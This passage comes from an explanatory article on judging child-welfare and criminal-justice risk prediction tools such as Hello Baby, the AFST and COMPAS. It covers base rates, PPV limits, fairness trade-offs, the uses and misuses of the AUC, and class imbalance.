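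In forecasting, by contrast, the family's circumstances usually come before the outcome, so a new population has a different mix of circumstances. If children in the same circumstances face the same risk as before, the predicted risks remain correct, but the TPR and TNR change because more or fewer children now score above the threshold.

Hello Baby's numbers illustrate this. Suppose the county applied the same formula and threshold to 10,000 children from families it already knew well, and flagged 4,000 of them instead of 500. Suppose also that the risk of removal stayed at 19.6% for flagged children and 0.9% for unflagged children. Then 784 flagged children and 52 unflagged children would be removed, for a base rate of 8.4%. The TPR would rise from 54% to 94%, and the FPR from 4% to 35%.

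An evaluator who didn't know this, and who put the original TPR and FPR into Bayes' rule with the new base rate, would predict a PPV of 55%. The true figure would still be 19.6%. (In practice it would probably rise a little, because the flagged group would include more families with very high scores.)

Some evidence suggests that real models behave this way. van Amsterdam compared the original AUCs of 342 models for heart and circulatory disease with their AUCs in 1,170 later validation studies. The AUC summarizes the TPR and FPR across all thresholds, so it should be less stable for forecasting models than for diagnostic ones. The variance of the relative change in AUC was about eight times as large for the forecasting models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). But only 16 validations were of diagnostic models, and these two categories only roughly match the direction of cause and effect.

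Even a diagnostic test's true positive and true negative rates can vary somewhat between populations. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, point out that most conditions come in degrees, and that tests make most of their mistakes on people close to the dividing line. A test will therefore make more errors in a population with many borderline cases than in one with only clear cases.

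They give the hypothetical example of a doctor who wants to test patients for bacterial infection, which 10% of them have. One study compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic and found a TPR and TNR of 97%, which implies a PPV of 78%. A second study tested people from the general population and found a TPR of 72% and a TNR of 92%, which implies a PPV of 50%. Both calculations use the correct base rate, but the first is wrong for this doctor because the study compared obviously ill people with obviously well ones.

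Usher-Smith and colleagues conclude that a test developed where a condition is common typically has a lower TPR and a higher TNR where the condition is rare. If that pattern holds in Allegheny County, both swapped figures above are too extreme. The AFST would wrongly flag fewer than 15.8% of newborns' families, so its PPV among births would be above 6%. Hello Baby would wrongly flag more than 4.1% of referred families, so its PPV among referrals would be below 78%.

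When a model that forecasts an outcome is used on a new population, it is generally safer to assume that the predicted risk at each score will hold than that the TPR and TNR will. But van Amsterdam notes that all of these can change if some third factor causes both the predictors and the outcome. For example, a parent's addiction could lead to a jail record and also endanger the child. An agency that adopts a model from elsewhere should measure the PPV on its own families.

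### Checking published figures

Evaluators often have only a published summary to work with. One equation will catch many of the mistakes in it:

flag rate × PPV = base rate × TPR

Both sides equal the share of the population that the model flags correctly, so they must agree apart from rounding. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* derives the same equation from the definitions of the rates.

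The check can help show which of two conflicting sets of figures to believe. The developers of the AFST tested four types of model on the same referrals, so all four must share one base rate. In the results table of the 2019 report by Vaithianathan and colleagues, each model's flag rate, PPV and TPR imply a base rate of 21.1%. For the chosen model, the text beside the table instead gives a flag rate of about 25%, a PPV of about 43% and a TPR of 55%. Those figures imply a base rate of 19.5%, so the table is the safer source.

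Since the TPR cannot exceed 100%, the equation also sets a ceiling on the PPV:

PPV ≤ base rate / flag rate

If an agency flags more families than will have the outcome, some of the flags must be false, however good the model is. Hello Baby flags 5% of births, but removals occur in 1.8%, so even a perfect ranking would have a PPV of only 36%.

The swapped labels in the 2025 Hello Baby paper are easy to spot because the printed precision of 54.10% is far above the 36% ceiling. The equation also fails with the printed labels, since 5% × 54.10% is 2.7% of births, while 1.813% × 19.93% is 0.36%. With the labels exchanged, the two sides are 1.00% and 0.98%. They still differ slightly because removals were slightly more common among the test births than in the whole cohort.

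Vaithianathan and colleagues describe both figures correctly in the text of their results section. Someone who read only the abstract would wrongly conclude that the model misses four in five removals but is right about most of the families it flags. That mistake could badly mislead an official deciding whether a flag justifies something more forceful than an offer of help.

The ceiling also explains why two tools with the same TPR can have such different PPVs, because a tool's PPV equals its TPR multiplied by its ceiling. The AFST's ceiling is 21.1% divided by 23.8%, or 89%, and Hello Baby's is 36%. Both tools have a TPR of about 54%, so each tool's PPV is about 54% of its ceiling. If Hello Baby also flagged its middle tier, it would flag about 29% of births in total and its ceiling would fall to roughly 6%. At most about one in 16 flags could then be true, however much the formula improved.

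### Relative risk

Developers often report the relative risk, which is how many times more common an outcome is among flagged people than among everyone else. It does not measure how common the outcome is in either group.

One example is the relative risk of death or near-death among Hello Baby's Priority children, which was 5.54. Vaithianathan and colleagues call this outcome "maltreatment-related" in their abstract, although it also includes accidents and other violence. The cohort of 52,520 births had about 93 such events. A relative risk of 5.54 implies that about 21 of them were among the 2,626 children with the highest scores and 72 were among the other 49,894.

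So about 0.8% of the flagged children died or nearly died in this way. Both this figure and the flagged group's 23% share of the events are uncertain because there were so few events. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk is 3.41 to 9.00, which corresponds to 0.5% to 1.1% of flagged children and 15% to 32% of events.

The same conversion works for any outcome if the flag rate (f), the base rate (p) and the relative risk (RR) are known:

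share of flagged people with the outcome = p × RR / (1 − f + f × RR)

share of all outcomes that the flags capture = f × RR / (1 − f + f × RR)

The table applies these formulas to several of the paper's outcomes. The removal row uses the test births, and the other rows use the whole cohort.

| Outcome within three years of birth | Base rate | Relative risk | Share of flagged families with the outcome | Share of all such outcomes in the flagged group |
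|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare case opened | 3.7% | 13.6 | 31% | 42% |
| Court removes child | 1.8% | 22 | 20% | 54% |
| Mother spends a night in jail | 1.0% | 30.5 | 12% | 62% |
| Child dies, any cause | 0.6% | 3.5 | 1.9% | 15% |
| Child dies or nearly dies from violence, accident or maltreatment | 0.18% | 5.5 | 0.8% | 23% |
| Mother dies | 0.04% | 27.4 | 0.5% | 59% |

The relative risk for a mother's death is twice that for a case opening, but a flagged family is about 60 times more likely to have a case opened than to lose the mother. Ranking these outcomes by relative risk therefore gives a poor idea of what a caseworker will find in a flagged family.

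A relative risk of 5.5 is still good evidence that a model trained on removals also identifies children in physical danger, but it gives little support for telling a worker that a particular flagged child is likely to suffer serious injury.

### Groups with different base rates

The base rate often differs between groups within one population, and the same flag then implies a different probability of the outcome for each group. Suppose a court removes 1% of children in one group and 3% in another, and a model has Hello Baby's TPR and FPR in both. Among 10,000 children in the first group, it correctly flags 54 and wrongly flags 405, for a PPV of 12%. Among 10,000 in the second, it correctly flags 162 and wrongly flags 397, for a PPV of 29%.

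This model treats the groups equally in the sense that its true positive rate and true negative rate are the same in both. But a flag in the first group is much weaker evidence that a child will be removed than a flag in the second, so by another standard the model treats the groups unequally.

The agency might set separate thresholds so that the PPV was 20% in both groups. If the TPR stayed at 54% in each, the FPR would have to be 2.2% in the first group and 6.7% in the second. Among families who would not have a child removed, those in the second group would then be three times as likely to be flagged.

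This conflict is unavoidable. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links the quantities in an identity, where *p* is the base rate and FNR is the false negative rate, or one minus the TPR:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation is Bayes' rule with the terms rearranged. If two groups have different values of *p*, an agency can equalize at most two of PPV, FPR and FNR across them. The exceptions are a model whose flags are never wrong and one that catches nobody, and both are of little practical interest.

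Chouldechova wrote the paper in response to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both claims were right for the data from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black defendants reoffended within two years, compared with 39% of white defendants.

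This difference in base rates explains part of ProPublica's finding. The odds of reoffending were 1.6 times as high among Black defendants as among white defendants, so by the identity, if PPV and TPR had been equal across the two groups, the FPR for Black defendants would also have been 1.6 times as high. The actual ratio was larger because the tool also flagged a greater share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did.

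This pattern can occur even when a model does not use race and gives identical records the same score. It also appeared in the earlier example, when the county ran Hello Baby's formula on families it already knew well. A flagged child faced the same 19.6% risk in both populations, but the FPR was 35% among the well-known families and 4% in the other population, because many more of the well-known families scored above the threshold.

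In their 2019 report on the AFST, Vaithianathan and colleagues found that flagged children were 3.1 times as likely to be removed as unflagged children among Black children, and 3.2 times as likely among other children. They took this as a sign that the model was not miscalibrated by race. Similar relative risks cannot establish that, because a ratio of three could come from removal rates of 30% for flagged children and 10% for unflagged children, or from rates of 60% and 20%. They also reported a slight difference in PPV, which they interpreted as non-Black children receiving scores that were somewhat too high compared with those of Black children.

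An agency should decide which of the three quantities to equalize based on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova analyzes harm only in cases where a high score brings a stricter penalty, and acknowledges that some tools use high scores to direct help. On a hotline, an unequal FPR means that one group undergoes more fruitless investigations. In a voluntary program such as Hello Baby, an unequal TPR is probably the more serious problem, because families in one group who need help are less likely to be offered it.

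The identity uses recorded base rates, but part of the difference in *p* may exist because courts treat one group more strictly. A model could then have the same PPV for removal in both groups, while a smaller share of its flags correctly identified actual harm in that group.

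## What the AUC says about a model and about a cut-off

Unlike the TPR, TNR and PPV, the AUC does not depend on where an agency sets its threshold. This is convenient for developers, who often have to compare models before anyone has decided how many families to flag. But it also makes the AUC weak evidence of how a model performs at the one or two thresholds the agency later uses.

### Three ways to read the area

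Hello Baby's AUC was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 0.95). The test births included about 244 removed children and 12,911 others, which makes about 3.15 million pairs of one removed child and one other child. Ignoring ties, the model put about 93% of these pairs in the right order and the remaining 220,000 or so in the wrong order.

The ROC curve gives another reading. It runs over FPRs from 0 to 1, and the area under a curve on an interval of length 1 equals the curve's average height. The AUC is therefore the average TPR over all possible FPRs, with each FPR counting equally. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, gives a similar formula for flag rates. If an agency were equally likely to flag any share of the population, from nobody to everybody, its average TPR would be

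p / 2 + (1 − p) × AUC

where p is the base rate. For Hello Baby, this comes to 0.92. The average would describe the county's plans only if the county were as likely to flag 90% of newborns as 5%.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a third interpretation of the AUC in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. If the threshold is set at each removed child's score in turn, the AUC equals one minus the average of the resulting FPRs.

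This reading is probably the most useful for a rare outcome, because an FPR converts directly into a number of families. Of every 10,000 children, 181 are removed and 9,819 stay at home. Hello Baby's average FPR is 7%, and 7% of 9,819 is about 690. So the average removed child ranks below about 690 children who stay at home, even though only 181 children are removed.

The removed children also vary widely around this average. Just over half of them score above the county's threshold, so at most 4.1% of the children who stay at home outrank them. For the average to reach 7%, the removed children below the threshold must rank, on average, behind 10% to 15% of the children who stay at home, or 1,000 to 1,500 children per 10,000 births.

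McDermott and colleagues' work also shows why the AUC is insensitive to where a model goes wrong. Suppose a removed child ranks immediately below a child who stayed at home, and a better formula swaps the two. The AUC rises by the same tiny amount wherever in the ranking this happens. In the Hello Baby test, it rises by one pair in 3.15 million. A swap near rank 660, where the Priority tier ends, can change which family the county contacts. A swap near rank 9,000 changes nothing for either family. (Precision-recall curves, which the next section covers, give more weight to mistakes near the top.)

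### Where the area comes from

Hello Baby's two tier thresholds also split the area under its ROC curve into three parts. The FPR is about 4% at the Priority threshold and about 28% at the Family Center threshold. Lowering the threshold can't reduce the TPR, which limits how much area can lie under each part of the curve.

| FPR range | Whom the county would flag | Area under Hello Baby's curve | Area for a random ranking |
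|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4% | Some or all of the Priority tier | At most 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 4% to 28% | Also some or all of the Family Center tier | About 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 28% to 100% | Also families in the lowest tier | About 0.7 | 0.46 |
| Total | | 0.93 | 0.50 |

About three quarters of the area under the curve comes from false positive rates above 28%. At those thresholds, the county would offer intensive services to more than a quarter of the families who would never have a child removed. The thresholds strict enough for the Priority tier contribute at most 0.02 of the AUC of 0.93.

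That comparison slightly overstates the problem with the AUC, because even a random ranking has a large area under its curve at high FPRs. Subtracting the random ranking's area from Hello Baby's leaves 0.43. More than half of this still comes from FPRs above 28%, and at most about 5% comes from the Priority range.

Vaithianathan and colleagues chose the settings of the Hello Baby model to maximize the AUC because, they explain, the program offers help in graduated amounts and so depends on the model to rank families across thresholds. This is a reasonable argument for looking beyond the top 5%, but the program has only two thresholds, and most of the area under the curve lies beyond both. A developer who knows the range of FPRs an agency could accept can measure the area within that range alone, which is called a partial AUC.

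### The area for a single cut-off

A list of yes/no flags has an ROC curve too. It has one point, at the flag's FPR and TPR, and straight lines join that point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). The area under the two lines is

(FPR × TPR) / 2 + (1 − FPR) × (TPR + 1) / 2

which simplifies to

(TPR + TNR) / 2

For Hello Baby's Priority flag, this is (54.1% + 95.9%) / 2, or 0.75.

Counting pairs gives the same answer. In 51.9% of pairs, the model flags the removed child and not the other child. In 1.9%, it does the reverse. In the remaining 46.2%, it flags both children or neither, and each of these ties counts as half. The total is 51.9% plus 23.1%, or 75%.

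Reducing the score to a flag discards information, which lowers the AUC from 0.93 to 0.75. Of the 83 removals per 10,000 births that the Priority flag misses, about 78 are in the Family Center tier. The full score ranks these children above most others, but the flag gives them the same value as children in the safest families in the county.

Some reports give the single cut-off area and call it the AUC. This can happen by accident, because statistical software will calculate an "AUC" from either a column of zeros and ones or a column of scores. For Hello Baby, an analyst could report 0.75 from the Priority flag, 0.84 from a flag covering the top two tiers, or 0.93 from the scores. A reader might think these figures describe three different models. If a report's AUC equals the average of its TPR and TNR, the analyst almost certainly calculated it from flags.

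The single cut-off area is a legitimate measure under its own name, which is usually balanced accuracy. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, call it macro-accuracy. But it has a serious weakness for rare outcomes, because one point of TPR counts as much as one point of TNR. A tool with Hello Baby's two rates swapped, so that its TPR was 96% and its TNR was 54%, would also have an area of 0.75. In 10,000 births, it would flag about 4,680 families instead of 500, and its PPV would be under 4% instead of 20%.

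The TPR and TNR at one threshold also leave the AUC uncertain. For the Priority flag, they show that 51.9% of pairs are correctly ordered and 1.9% wrongly ordered, but not how the model orders the tied pairs, so Hello Baby's AUC could have been anywhere from 0.52 to 0.98. Knowing the AUC leaves the TPR at a threshold even more uncertain. A model with an AUC of 0.93 and an FPR of 4.1% could in principle have a TPR anywhere from 0 to 97%. Real models seldom come near these extremes, but they can differ a lot.

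### Equal AUCs, unequal flags

An example with bell-shaped (normal) scores shows how much models with the same AUC can differ. Suppose three models each have an AUC of 0.80, and an agency sets each threshold so that the FPR is 5%. The models differ only in how widely the scores of the cases, the people who have the outcome, are spread. The standard deviation of the cases' scores is half that of everyone else's in the "narrow" model, the same in the "equal" model, and twice as large in the "wide" model.

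Measure scores in standard deviations above the average person without the outcome. If the average case is *m* above that person and the cases' standard deviation is *s*, then

AUC = Φ(m / √(1 + s²))

TPR = Φ((m − t) / s)

where *t* is the threshold and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. An FPR of 5% puts *t* at 1.64. An AUC of 0.80 requires *m* to be 0.94 in the narrow model, 1.19 in the equal model and 1.88 in the wide one.

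| Model | TPR at 5% FPR | True flags per 10,000 people | False flags per 10,000 people | PPV | TPR at 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8% | 16 | 490 | 3% | 97% |
| Equal | 32% | 65 | 490 | 12% | 88% |
| Wide | 55% | 109 | 490 | 18% | 83% |

The counts assume a base rate of 2%, or 200 cases in 10,000 people. All three models produce the same number of false flags, but the wide model finds nearly seven times as many cases as the narrow one.

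In the narrow model, nearly every case scores slightly above average risk, so few reach a strict threshold. In the wide model, many cases score very high, but others score about the same as anybody else. The narrow model is therefore better for ruling people out. At an FPR of 50%, it catches 97% of cases, against 83% for the wide model. AUC does not distinguish between the two models, but an agency that wants to visit a few families should prefer the wide one, and an agency that wants to clear half its caseload safely should prefer the narrow one.

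Hello Baby's scores seem to be less spread out for removed children than for other children. Its two published thresholds fit a curve of this type in which the spread for removed children is about two thirds of the spread for the others. Two points are weak evidence for the shape of a whole curve, but the fitted curve has an AUC of 0.93, which matches the published figure. A model with the same AUC and equal spreads would catch about 64% of removals at the county's false positive rate, or 115 per 10,000 births instead of 98.

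The ROC curves of the narrow and wide models cross at an FPR of about 27%. When two curves cross, neither model is better at every threshold, and the one with the larger AUC can be worse over almost the whole range that an agency would use. Hand argues that curves are likely to cross in practice because developers usually improve a model in small steps, so the models they compare have similar curves, and similar curves usually cross somewhere. Hand cites a study by Foster Provost and colleagues that compared several methods on ten standard datasets. Only one dataset had a method that did best at every threshold.

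If two models' ROC curves do not cross, the model with the higher curve has the larger AUC and a TPR at least as high at every false positive rate, so choosing by AUC is safe. An evaluator should therefore ask for the curves. If the agency has already chosen a flag rate, comparing the models' TPRs at that rate is a more direct way to choose between them.

### The case against AUC as a defense of risk tools

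The fullest critique of how public agencies use the AUC is *The Misuse of AUC* (2023), by Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union. It examines tools used in criminal justice, child welfare and schools, including the AFST and the Los Angeles model. It concludes that agencies' use of the AUC to validate such tools is often invalid, and that this use presents policy choices as technical ones.

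They trace the problem to a change in how people used the AUC. In the 1980s, statisticians treated it as a summary of the ROC curve and compared models with formal significance tests. In the 1990s, machine learning researchers adopted it as a replacement for accuracy, which works badly when outcomes are rare or one error is worse than the other. The AUC was attractive because nobody had to state how bad each error was. Some researchers later called it simply superior to accuracy, and the statistical care of the earlier work largely disappeared.

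They argue that agencies treat the AUC as a measure of accuracy, which it is not. In their example of ten people, five of whom have the outcome, one model has an AUC of 0.84 and another has 0.64. With the threshold in the middle of the ranking, the model with the higher AUC classifies 60% of people correctly and the other classifies 80%. In a second example, each model uses its most accurate threshold, and the model with the higher AUC (0.88 against 0.84) is still less accurate (80% against 90%).

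These examples are correct, and they show that a higher AUC does not guarantee higher accuracy. But this is a weak objection to the AUC when the outcome is rare, because a model that flags nobody can be more accurate than a useful one.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues then try to describe the link between the two measures with a formula from Cortes and Mohri's *AUC Optimization vs. Error Rate Minimization*. The formula gives the average AUC of a model with a given error rate, which is one minus its accuracy. When half the population has the outcome, the average AUC equals the accuracy. When the outcome is less common, the average AUC is lower for the same error rate. The rarest outcome in their table affects 10% of people. At that rate, a model with a 5% error rate has an average AUC of about 0.76, and one with a 10% error rate has an average AUC of 0.50.

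The formula assumes that every ranking with a given number of errors is equally likely, as Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues state. The Hello Baby model makes 485 errors per 10,000 births (4.9%), and 98.2% of the children do not have the outcome. With those figures, the formula gives an average AUC of about −0.4, while the model's actual AUC is 0.93. An AUC cannot be negative, so the formula does not apply to a model like this one.

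In each row of the table with an uncommon outcome, the average AUC falls to 0.50 when there are as many errors as cases. By this reasoning, any model with more errors than cases should rank people worse than chance. But screening models for rare outcomes routinely make more errors than there are cases, because most of their flags are false positives.

The Los Angeles model is a milder test because its outcome is more common. The model's error rate at the threshold for enhanced support is about 12.4%, calculated from the base rate, PPV and TPR that Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues report. That is below the base rate of 13.8%, so the formula at least gives a possible answer. It gives about 0.56, and the nearest entry in the table is 0.60, but the model's AUC is 0.83.

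The assumption fails because real errors are not random. A case that a model misses usually scores just below the threshold, not at the bottom of the list, as with the 78 missed removals in Hello Baby's middle tier. Even if cases on each side of Hello Baby's threshold were ranked at random, the AUC would be 0.75, the area calculated from the single cut-off.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also use the table to draw a conclusion that is too generous to PATTERN, one of the tools they criticize. The US Department of Justice uses PATTERN to estimate whether people leaving federal prison will be rearrested or returned to custody. Its scale for violent offenses had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 in a sample where 15% of people were rearrested for a suspected act of violence. The researchers infer an error rate of about 7.5% in the average case, and warn that even this rate could mean missing half of the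 people rearrested.

But they also report that only 35% of the men the violence scale would rate high risk had the outcome. Because most of those flags are false, the high-risk threshold must have a higher error rate than flagging nobody, which would be wrong for roughly 15% of the men. The threshold's error rate is therefore at least twice the figure they took from the table.

An evaluator should not convert an AUC into an error rate, or the reverse, even where the formula applies, because a given value of one can go with a range of values of the other. Cortes and Mohri found that the AUC varies noticeably between models with the same error rate when the outcome is uncommon or errors are frequent.

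Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues are more persuasive about thresholds. Developers commonly choose a model by its AUC and set the threshold afterwards, so people who later argue about the threshold take the model for granted. This can lead to the wrong choice of model. Among the three normal models, for example, the best one depends on how many people the agency means to flag. The Department of Justice has moved PATTERN's thresholds several times, partly to reduce racial disparities. These policy decisions would not have changed the AUC, but they directly affected prisoners, whose risk category helps determine whether they can earn credit toward earlier release.

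They also point out that the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If developers halved every predicted probability, a family with a 40% risk would appear to have a 20% risk, but the AUC would not change. An agency that sorts people into low, medium and high groups by fixed probabilities would then put many of them in the wrong group. Hello Baby's tiers would not change, because the county defines them by rank.

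### What counts as a good AUC

Many reports grade the AUC, but there is no agreed scale. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues found that the grades conflict even among criminal justice tools. HireVue, which sells hiring software, wrote that values above 0.60 suggest a model can separate two groups "fairly well". Mathematica, a research organization, treated 0.70 as the start of "a strong model fit" in a report for the US Department of Education on predicting which pupils would struggle at school. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues describe the Los Angeles model's 0.83 as "very good" to "excellent", citing conventional rules of thumb.

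Such grades do not depend on the base rate or the threshold. By the Mathematica standard, the narrow, equal and wide models would all be rated strong, although 97% of the narrow model's flags are false. Hello Baby, with an AUC of 0.93, would get a much better grade than the second AFST, with 0.76, even though 20% of Hello Baby's flags are correct compared with 48% of the AFST's.

The AUC also depends on how much risk varies within the population. Suppose a model gives every child's exact risk. In one population, half of the children have a 10% risk and half have a 20% risk. In another, half have a 1% risk and half have a 29% risk. The base rate is 15% in both, but the model's AUC is 0.60 in the first and 0.77 in the second. Someone judging the model by its AUC would rate it lower in the first population, even though no model could do better there.

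This probably explains part of the gap between Hello Baby and the AFST. A cohort of births, unlike a set of hotline referrals, includes thousands of families with almost no chance of a removal, and most models would rank them correctly. A difference between two tools' AUCs is good evidence about their formulas only if the developers tested both on the same people.

The developers of PATTERN described it as "15% more predictive" than other criminal justice tools. According to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, they based this claim on AUCs about 15% above the average that other tools' developers had reported. The percentage is arbitrary because a random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 rather than zero. A model with an AUC of 0.77 scores 15% higher than one with an AUC of 0.67. Some researchers instead report the Gini coefficient (2 × AUC − 1), which is zero for a random ranking. On that scale, the same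 two models score 0.54 and 0.34, a 59% difference.

### Comparing AUCs between racial groups

Developers often calculate the AUC separately for each racial group and present similar values as evidence that a tool is fair. A 2020 Department of Justice report called PATTERN neutral because its AUCs for different groups were nearly equal. The 2019 report on the AFST gave an AUC of 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for other children, and from this concluded only that the tool was slightly better at predicting outcomes for children who were not Black.

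A group's AUC depends only on how the tool ranks members of that group against each other, so it does not measure whether the tool scores the whole group too high or too low. Suppose the equal-spread model from the earlier example is used on two groups, with an AUC of 0.80 and an FPR of 5% in each. Adding half a standard deviation to every score in one group does not change the order within that group, so both AUCs are still 0.80. But at the same cut-off, that group's FPR rises from 5% to about 13%, and its TPR from 32% to 52%.

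Comparing pairs across the groups would reveal the change. Before it, a case from either group outranked a non-case from the other 80% of the time. Afterwards, a case from the group with raised scores outranks a non-case from the other group 88% of the time, but a case from the other group outranks a non-case from the group with raised scores only 69% of the time. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues cite work by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou that also concludes that equal AUCs within groups do not establish that a score is fair.

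The Los Angeles figures show that a group's AUC can be a poor guide to how its members are flagged. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues published the AUC, base rate, PPV and TPR for four groups, and the FPR can be calculated from the last three.

| Group | AUC | Base rate | TPR | PPV | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.840 | 8.0% | 38.4% | 67.7% | 1.6% |
| White | 0.845 | 12.9% | 41.8% | 53.3% | 5.4% |
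| Hispanic | 0.824 | 13.3% | 37.2% | 56.2% | 4.4% |
| Black | 0.805 | 19.7% | 48.4% | 58.0% | 8.6% |

The AUCs for white children and for Asian or Pacific Islander children are almost identical, yet among children who were not removed, the model flagged white children more than three times as often. The AUC for Black children is only four points below that for white children, but their FPR is more than 50% higher. Much of the difference in FPRs follows from the groups' different base rates, and it does not by itself prove that the model is unfair. But the AUCs could not have settled whether the model is fair. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues also compared how often flags were right in each group.

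A lower AUC in one group does not prove unfairness either. If risk varies less among the Black children referred in Allegheny County than among the others, even a model that estimated every child's risk exactly could have a lower AUC for them. This might explain the gap between 0.74 and 0.77, or the records might be less informative about Black families. An evaluator cannot tell which explanation is right from the two AUCs alone, and would need to check whether children with the same score face the same risk in each group.

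### Does the AUC judge every model by the same standard?

Hand raised a more fundamental objection in 2009 that applies even when the ROC curves do not cross. Each threshold is the best choice under some view of how bad a missed case is relative to a false flag. For example, if a missed case is nine times as bad, an agency should flag everyone whose risk is above 10%. An average over thresholds is therefore also an average over these views.

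Hand worked out the weights the AUC gives to different views of how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, assuming the user always picks the best threshold for each view. The weight on each view equals the share of people whose risk, given their score, is at that view's threshold. With those weights, a model's average loss is proportional to one minus its AUC. But two models give the same people different scores, so the weights differ between models. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimeters, then comparing the numbers.

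In one of Hand's examples, two models both have an AUC of 0.75. One model's AUC gives about 70% of its weight to the assumption that a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, and the other's gives that assumption no weight. Hand calls this absurd, because how bad it is to miss a case depends on the problem, not on the model used to find cases.

The weights are also strange for a single model when the outcome is rare. About 71% of Hello Baby's births fall in the lowest tier, where roughly one child in 1,300 is later removed. By Hand's derivation, the AUC therefore gives about 71% of its weight to views under which families at around that risk would be worth flagging. Those views typically treat a missed removal as more than a thousand times as bad as an unnecessary offer of help. Only 5% of the weight goes to views that would put the threshold within the Priority tier.

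Hand proposed an alternative, the H measure, which applies one fixed set of weights to every model. AUC and H can rank the same models in opposite orders. On a small set of bank customers, Hand compared two simple models that predicted whether a customer would turn out to be good or bad. One had the higher AUC (0.591 against 0.567) but the lower H (0.035 against 0.038). Both models were poor and the differences were small, so the example doesn't show which model a bank should use.

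The H measure's original default is awkward for rare outcomes because Hand's weights peak where the two errors are equally bad. An agency that considered them equally bad would flag only families more likely than not to have a child removed, whereas Hello Baby's Priority families have an average risk of 20%. Hand acknowledged that the default was partly arbitrary and said that anyone with real knowledge of how bad each error is should use that knowledge instead. In their software documentation, Anagnostopoulos and Hand recommend a later default designed with very unbalanced data in mind, and the software also lets users set their own weights.

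Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied in 2011 that the AUC can be interpreted without using a different standard for each model. They note that Hand's objection applies only to the AUC as an average of how well a model classifies people, not to the AUC as the share of correctly ordered pairs, which involves no costs. Even for the average, they argue, the problem comes from assuming that users always choose the best threshold. Users often do not know which threshold is best, and one that was best on past data may not be best on new cases.

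They drop that assumption. Draw a cost ratio at random, with every balance between the two errors equally likely, and separately set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen person. When the costs also allow for the base rate, the average loss is

(1 − AUC) / 2 + 1/4

The same weights on costs now apply to every model, and a higher AUC always means a lower average loss. Flach and colleagues also show that the H measure is a variation on an existing measure, the area under the cost curve. They consider the H measure's default weights at least as arbitrary as treating all costs as equally likely.

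The reply shows mathematically that the AUC can be a consistent average of classification performance. But that average describes an agency that sets its threshold at the score of a randomly chosen family, without regard to costs or staffing. Hand's version describes an agency that always chooses the best threshold for its priorities, but whose priorities depend on which model it uses. Neither describes Allegheny County, which decided to flag 5% of births and has a program built to that size.

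One minus the average loss is the average of (TPR + TNR) / 2 over the randomly chosen thresholds, which is about 0.72 for Hello Baby. A perfect ranking would reach only 0.75, because most of the random thresholds would be too high or too low. At the threshold the county uses, which flags 5% of births, Hello Baby scores 0.75. A perfect ranking that flagged the same share would score 0.98.

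## Handling class imbalance and small numbers of events

Machine learning researchers call data imbalanced when one outcome is much more common than the other. Hello Baby's training data are an extreme case, with only about 710 of the 39,365 births ending in removal. People blame "class imbalance" for three separate problems. First, a low base rate makes most flags false. Second, only some summary measures depend on the base rate, so the same model can look excellent on one measure and poor on another. Third, a rare outcome may leave too few events to fit or test a model reliably. Collecting more records helps only with the third problem, and resampling, the usual remedy for imbalance, solves none of them.

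### What the base rate does on its own

A model can rank people equally well in two populations even though the people it flags are much more likely to have the outcome in one than in the other. Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) give an example from suicide prevention in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*. They used records of about 3.1 million mental health visits, one per patient, and 0.92% of the patients attempted suicide within 90 days of the visit. By sampling visits with and without attempts, they made one dataset with half that event rate and another with double. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, to each.

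| | Event rate 0.46% | Event rate 1.84% |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.867 | 0.868 |
| TPR when flagging the top 5% | 52% | 49% |
| PPV when flagging the top 5% | 4.7% | 18.1% |

The PPV is almost four times as high in the second dataset because the event is four times as common. The AUC hardly differs.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence, makes the same point. It pairs an AUC of 0.70 with a PPV of about 70% when half the population has the outcome, 25% when a tenth does, and 10% when 3% do. The last two figures are too high unless the threshold also gets stricter as the outcome gets rarer. A PPV of 70% at a base rate of 50% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.3. At the same TPR and FPR, the PPV would be 21% at a base rate of 10% and 7% at 3%.

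No adjustment to the data can change how many families have the outcome, so an agency that wants a higher PPV needs better predictors, a stricter threshold or a higher-risk population.

### Precision-recall curves and average precision

The precision-recall curve plots the PPV against the TPR as the threshold is lowered. It starts where only the few people with the highest scores are flagged and ends where everyone is flagged, so that the TPR is 100% and the PPV equals the base rate. Unlike the ROC curve, it directly shows the proportion of flagged people who have the outcome.

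Average precision summarizes the precision-recall curve in one number. To calculate it, an analyst goes down the ranked list and, at each person who has the outcome, records the PPV among everyone ranked that high or higher. Average precision is the mean of those values. It approximates the area under the curve, and many reports use the two terms interchangeably.

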